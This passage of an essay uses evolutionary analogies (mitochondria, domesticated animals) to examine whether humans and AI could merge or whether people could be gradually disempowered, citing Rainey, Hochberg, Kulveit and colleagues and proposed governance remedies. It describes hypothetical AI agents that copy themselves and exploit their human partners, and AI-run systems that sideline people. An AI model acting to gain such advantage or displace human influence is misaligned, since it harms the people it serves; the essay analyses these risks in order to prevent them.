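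A small advantage can reach that level if agents copy themselves often. If they go through 50 rounds of copying for each round of business growth, pushy agents need to gain only 0.5 per cent a round, since 1.005⁵⁰ is about 1.28. AI generations may be far shorter than the life of a business, let alone a human life, so this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes selection will favour good partnerships. The example also assumes agents stay with one business. If they moved freely between Ann and Ben, the two businesses would soon have similar agents, and Ann would lose her advantage.

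### What ties the partners together in a cell

Cells largely solved this problem by tying the partners' reproduction together. A mitochondrion can't live elsewhere, and it reaches the next generation only if its cell does. In most animals, mitochondria also come only from the mother, so different lines of mitochondria seldom compete inside one cell. Rainey thinks inheriting AI from a single parent would be most effective for the same reason.

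Some conflict still remains. In many plant species, certain mitochondrial genes stop a plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so these genes can spread even though the plant loses half its ways of reproducing.

An AI does not meet the condition if people can copy it without its human partner. A company can run a million copies of a model without adding a user, and the model can continue after any particular user dies. Users can also change models. AI needs some people but no particular person, unlike a mitochondrion, which needs the cell it lives in. Mutual dependence between AI and humanity as a whole therefore does little to tie an AI's fate to its user's.

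Engineers could tie humans and AI more closely together. Hinton's mortal computers, whose knowledge is lost when the hardware breaks, would be much harder to copy, and a designer might make one that works with only one person. But it would have to compete with AI that any company could copy, so it would probably need legal protection.

### What the weaker partner loses

A successful transition might still be bad for people. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion probably had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have only 37. Genes in the nucleus now encode nearly all the proteins that mitochondria need. In his 2026 paper, Rainey points out that the lineage that starts a transition does not necessarily end up in charge. People might become like mitochondria in a human-AI individual, essential but subordinate, even though they invented AI.

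Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise reports that people might become subcomponents of a whole that AI coordinates. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change need not be threatening, because many evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. His argument is a good reason to expect the whole to last, but not to expect the people within it to do well.

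Domesticated animals are a more familiar example, although they have not merged with people into one evolutionary individual. Domestic pigs have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boars of the same body size. By the standards of natural selection, chickens have done extremely well out of their partnership with people. They are the most numerous birds on Earth, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, but farmers kill most of those bred for meat when they are a few weeks old. Dogs show that a dependent species can have a much better life, but in both cases people, as the stronger partner, decide how the animals live.

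Humans reproduce too slowly for AI to change them genetically within a few decades. Companies and governments can much more quickly change what people learn, which jobs they do and whom they obey, so losses in those areas would come first.

The parts of an evolutionary individual also need not share one mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), a response to Rainey and Hochberg, lists five levels of human-AI integration. They run from using a tool, through relying on AI to organise information, to a shared mind in which person and AI jointly maintain and revise memories in line with the person's goals. Shi considers the second level common and the fifth "not established". The merger reply needs something like the fifth, but evolution could produce a tightly linked unit without a shared mind.

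### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence without any transition. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if no AI plans a takeover or disobeys.

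The losses can also reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker labour laws. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters who object. People may still be able to vote, but they get their information from AI systems, and a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' labour. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of control could be permanent and might even end in extinction.

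Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* illustrates the competitive pressure with two hypothetical states run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every need, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second becomes more powerful and may take over the first.

How soon this happens depends on the speed of growth. Suppose that each economy would grow by 10 per cent a year if it reinvested everything, and that its growth falls in proportion to the share it spends on people. A state that spends 20 per cent then grows by 8 per cent a year, and one that spends 5 per cent grows by 9.5 per cent. If they start equal, the second economy is about twice as large after 50 years. If full reinvestment would instead double an economy every year, the second gets that far ahead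 in less than nine years, so the more generous state has very little time to respond rather than decades.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent because their governments don't need to tax many people. Several are dictatorships, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive after a government stops depending on its citizens' work, at least if they existed beforehand. But Norway still needs people to run its oil industry, its army and everything else, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

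### Replies from governance

Critics of the disempowerment argument can reply that people would resist losing influence. AI systems that did what their users wanted could warn them that this was happening and help them organise. This reply is strong if most people have such an AI, but weaker if the best AI works for governments and large companies, or if each user benefits from handing over another decision while everyone shares the harm.

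Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions, taxing the income it produces and strengthening democratic institutions. Hendrycks also proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, restricting what the systems can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. All these measures would change which AI systems succeed, much as the researchers' choices determined which bacterial communities survived.

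But the researchers were outside the wells and had no stake in which colour won. Governments compete with one another, so each has a reason to exempt its own army and companies. The Scientific American article calls for people to keep an economic role and for countries to apply the rules fairly consistently worldwide. Consistency matters more than the particular role. A country that pays people to do work that machines do better, or supports them with a generous income from taxes on AI, will fall behind rivals that don't.

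An agreement among a few countries might be enough if they controlled the supply of advanced chips, because other countries could not then expand their AI very fast. The members would need to be able to check one another's data centres, and to reach the agreement while their governments still depended on voters, workers and soldiers who wanted it.
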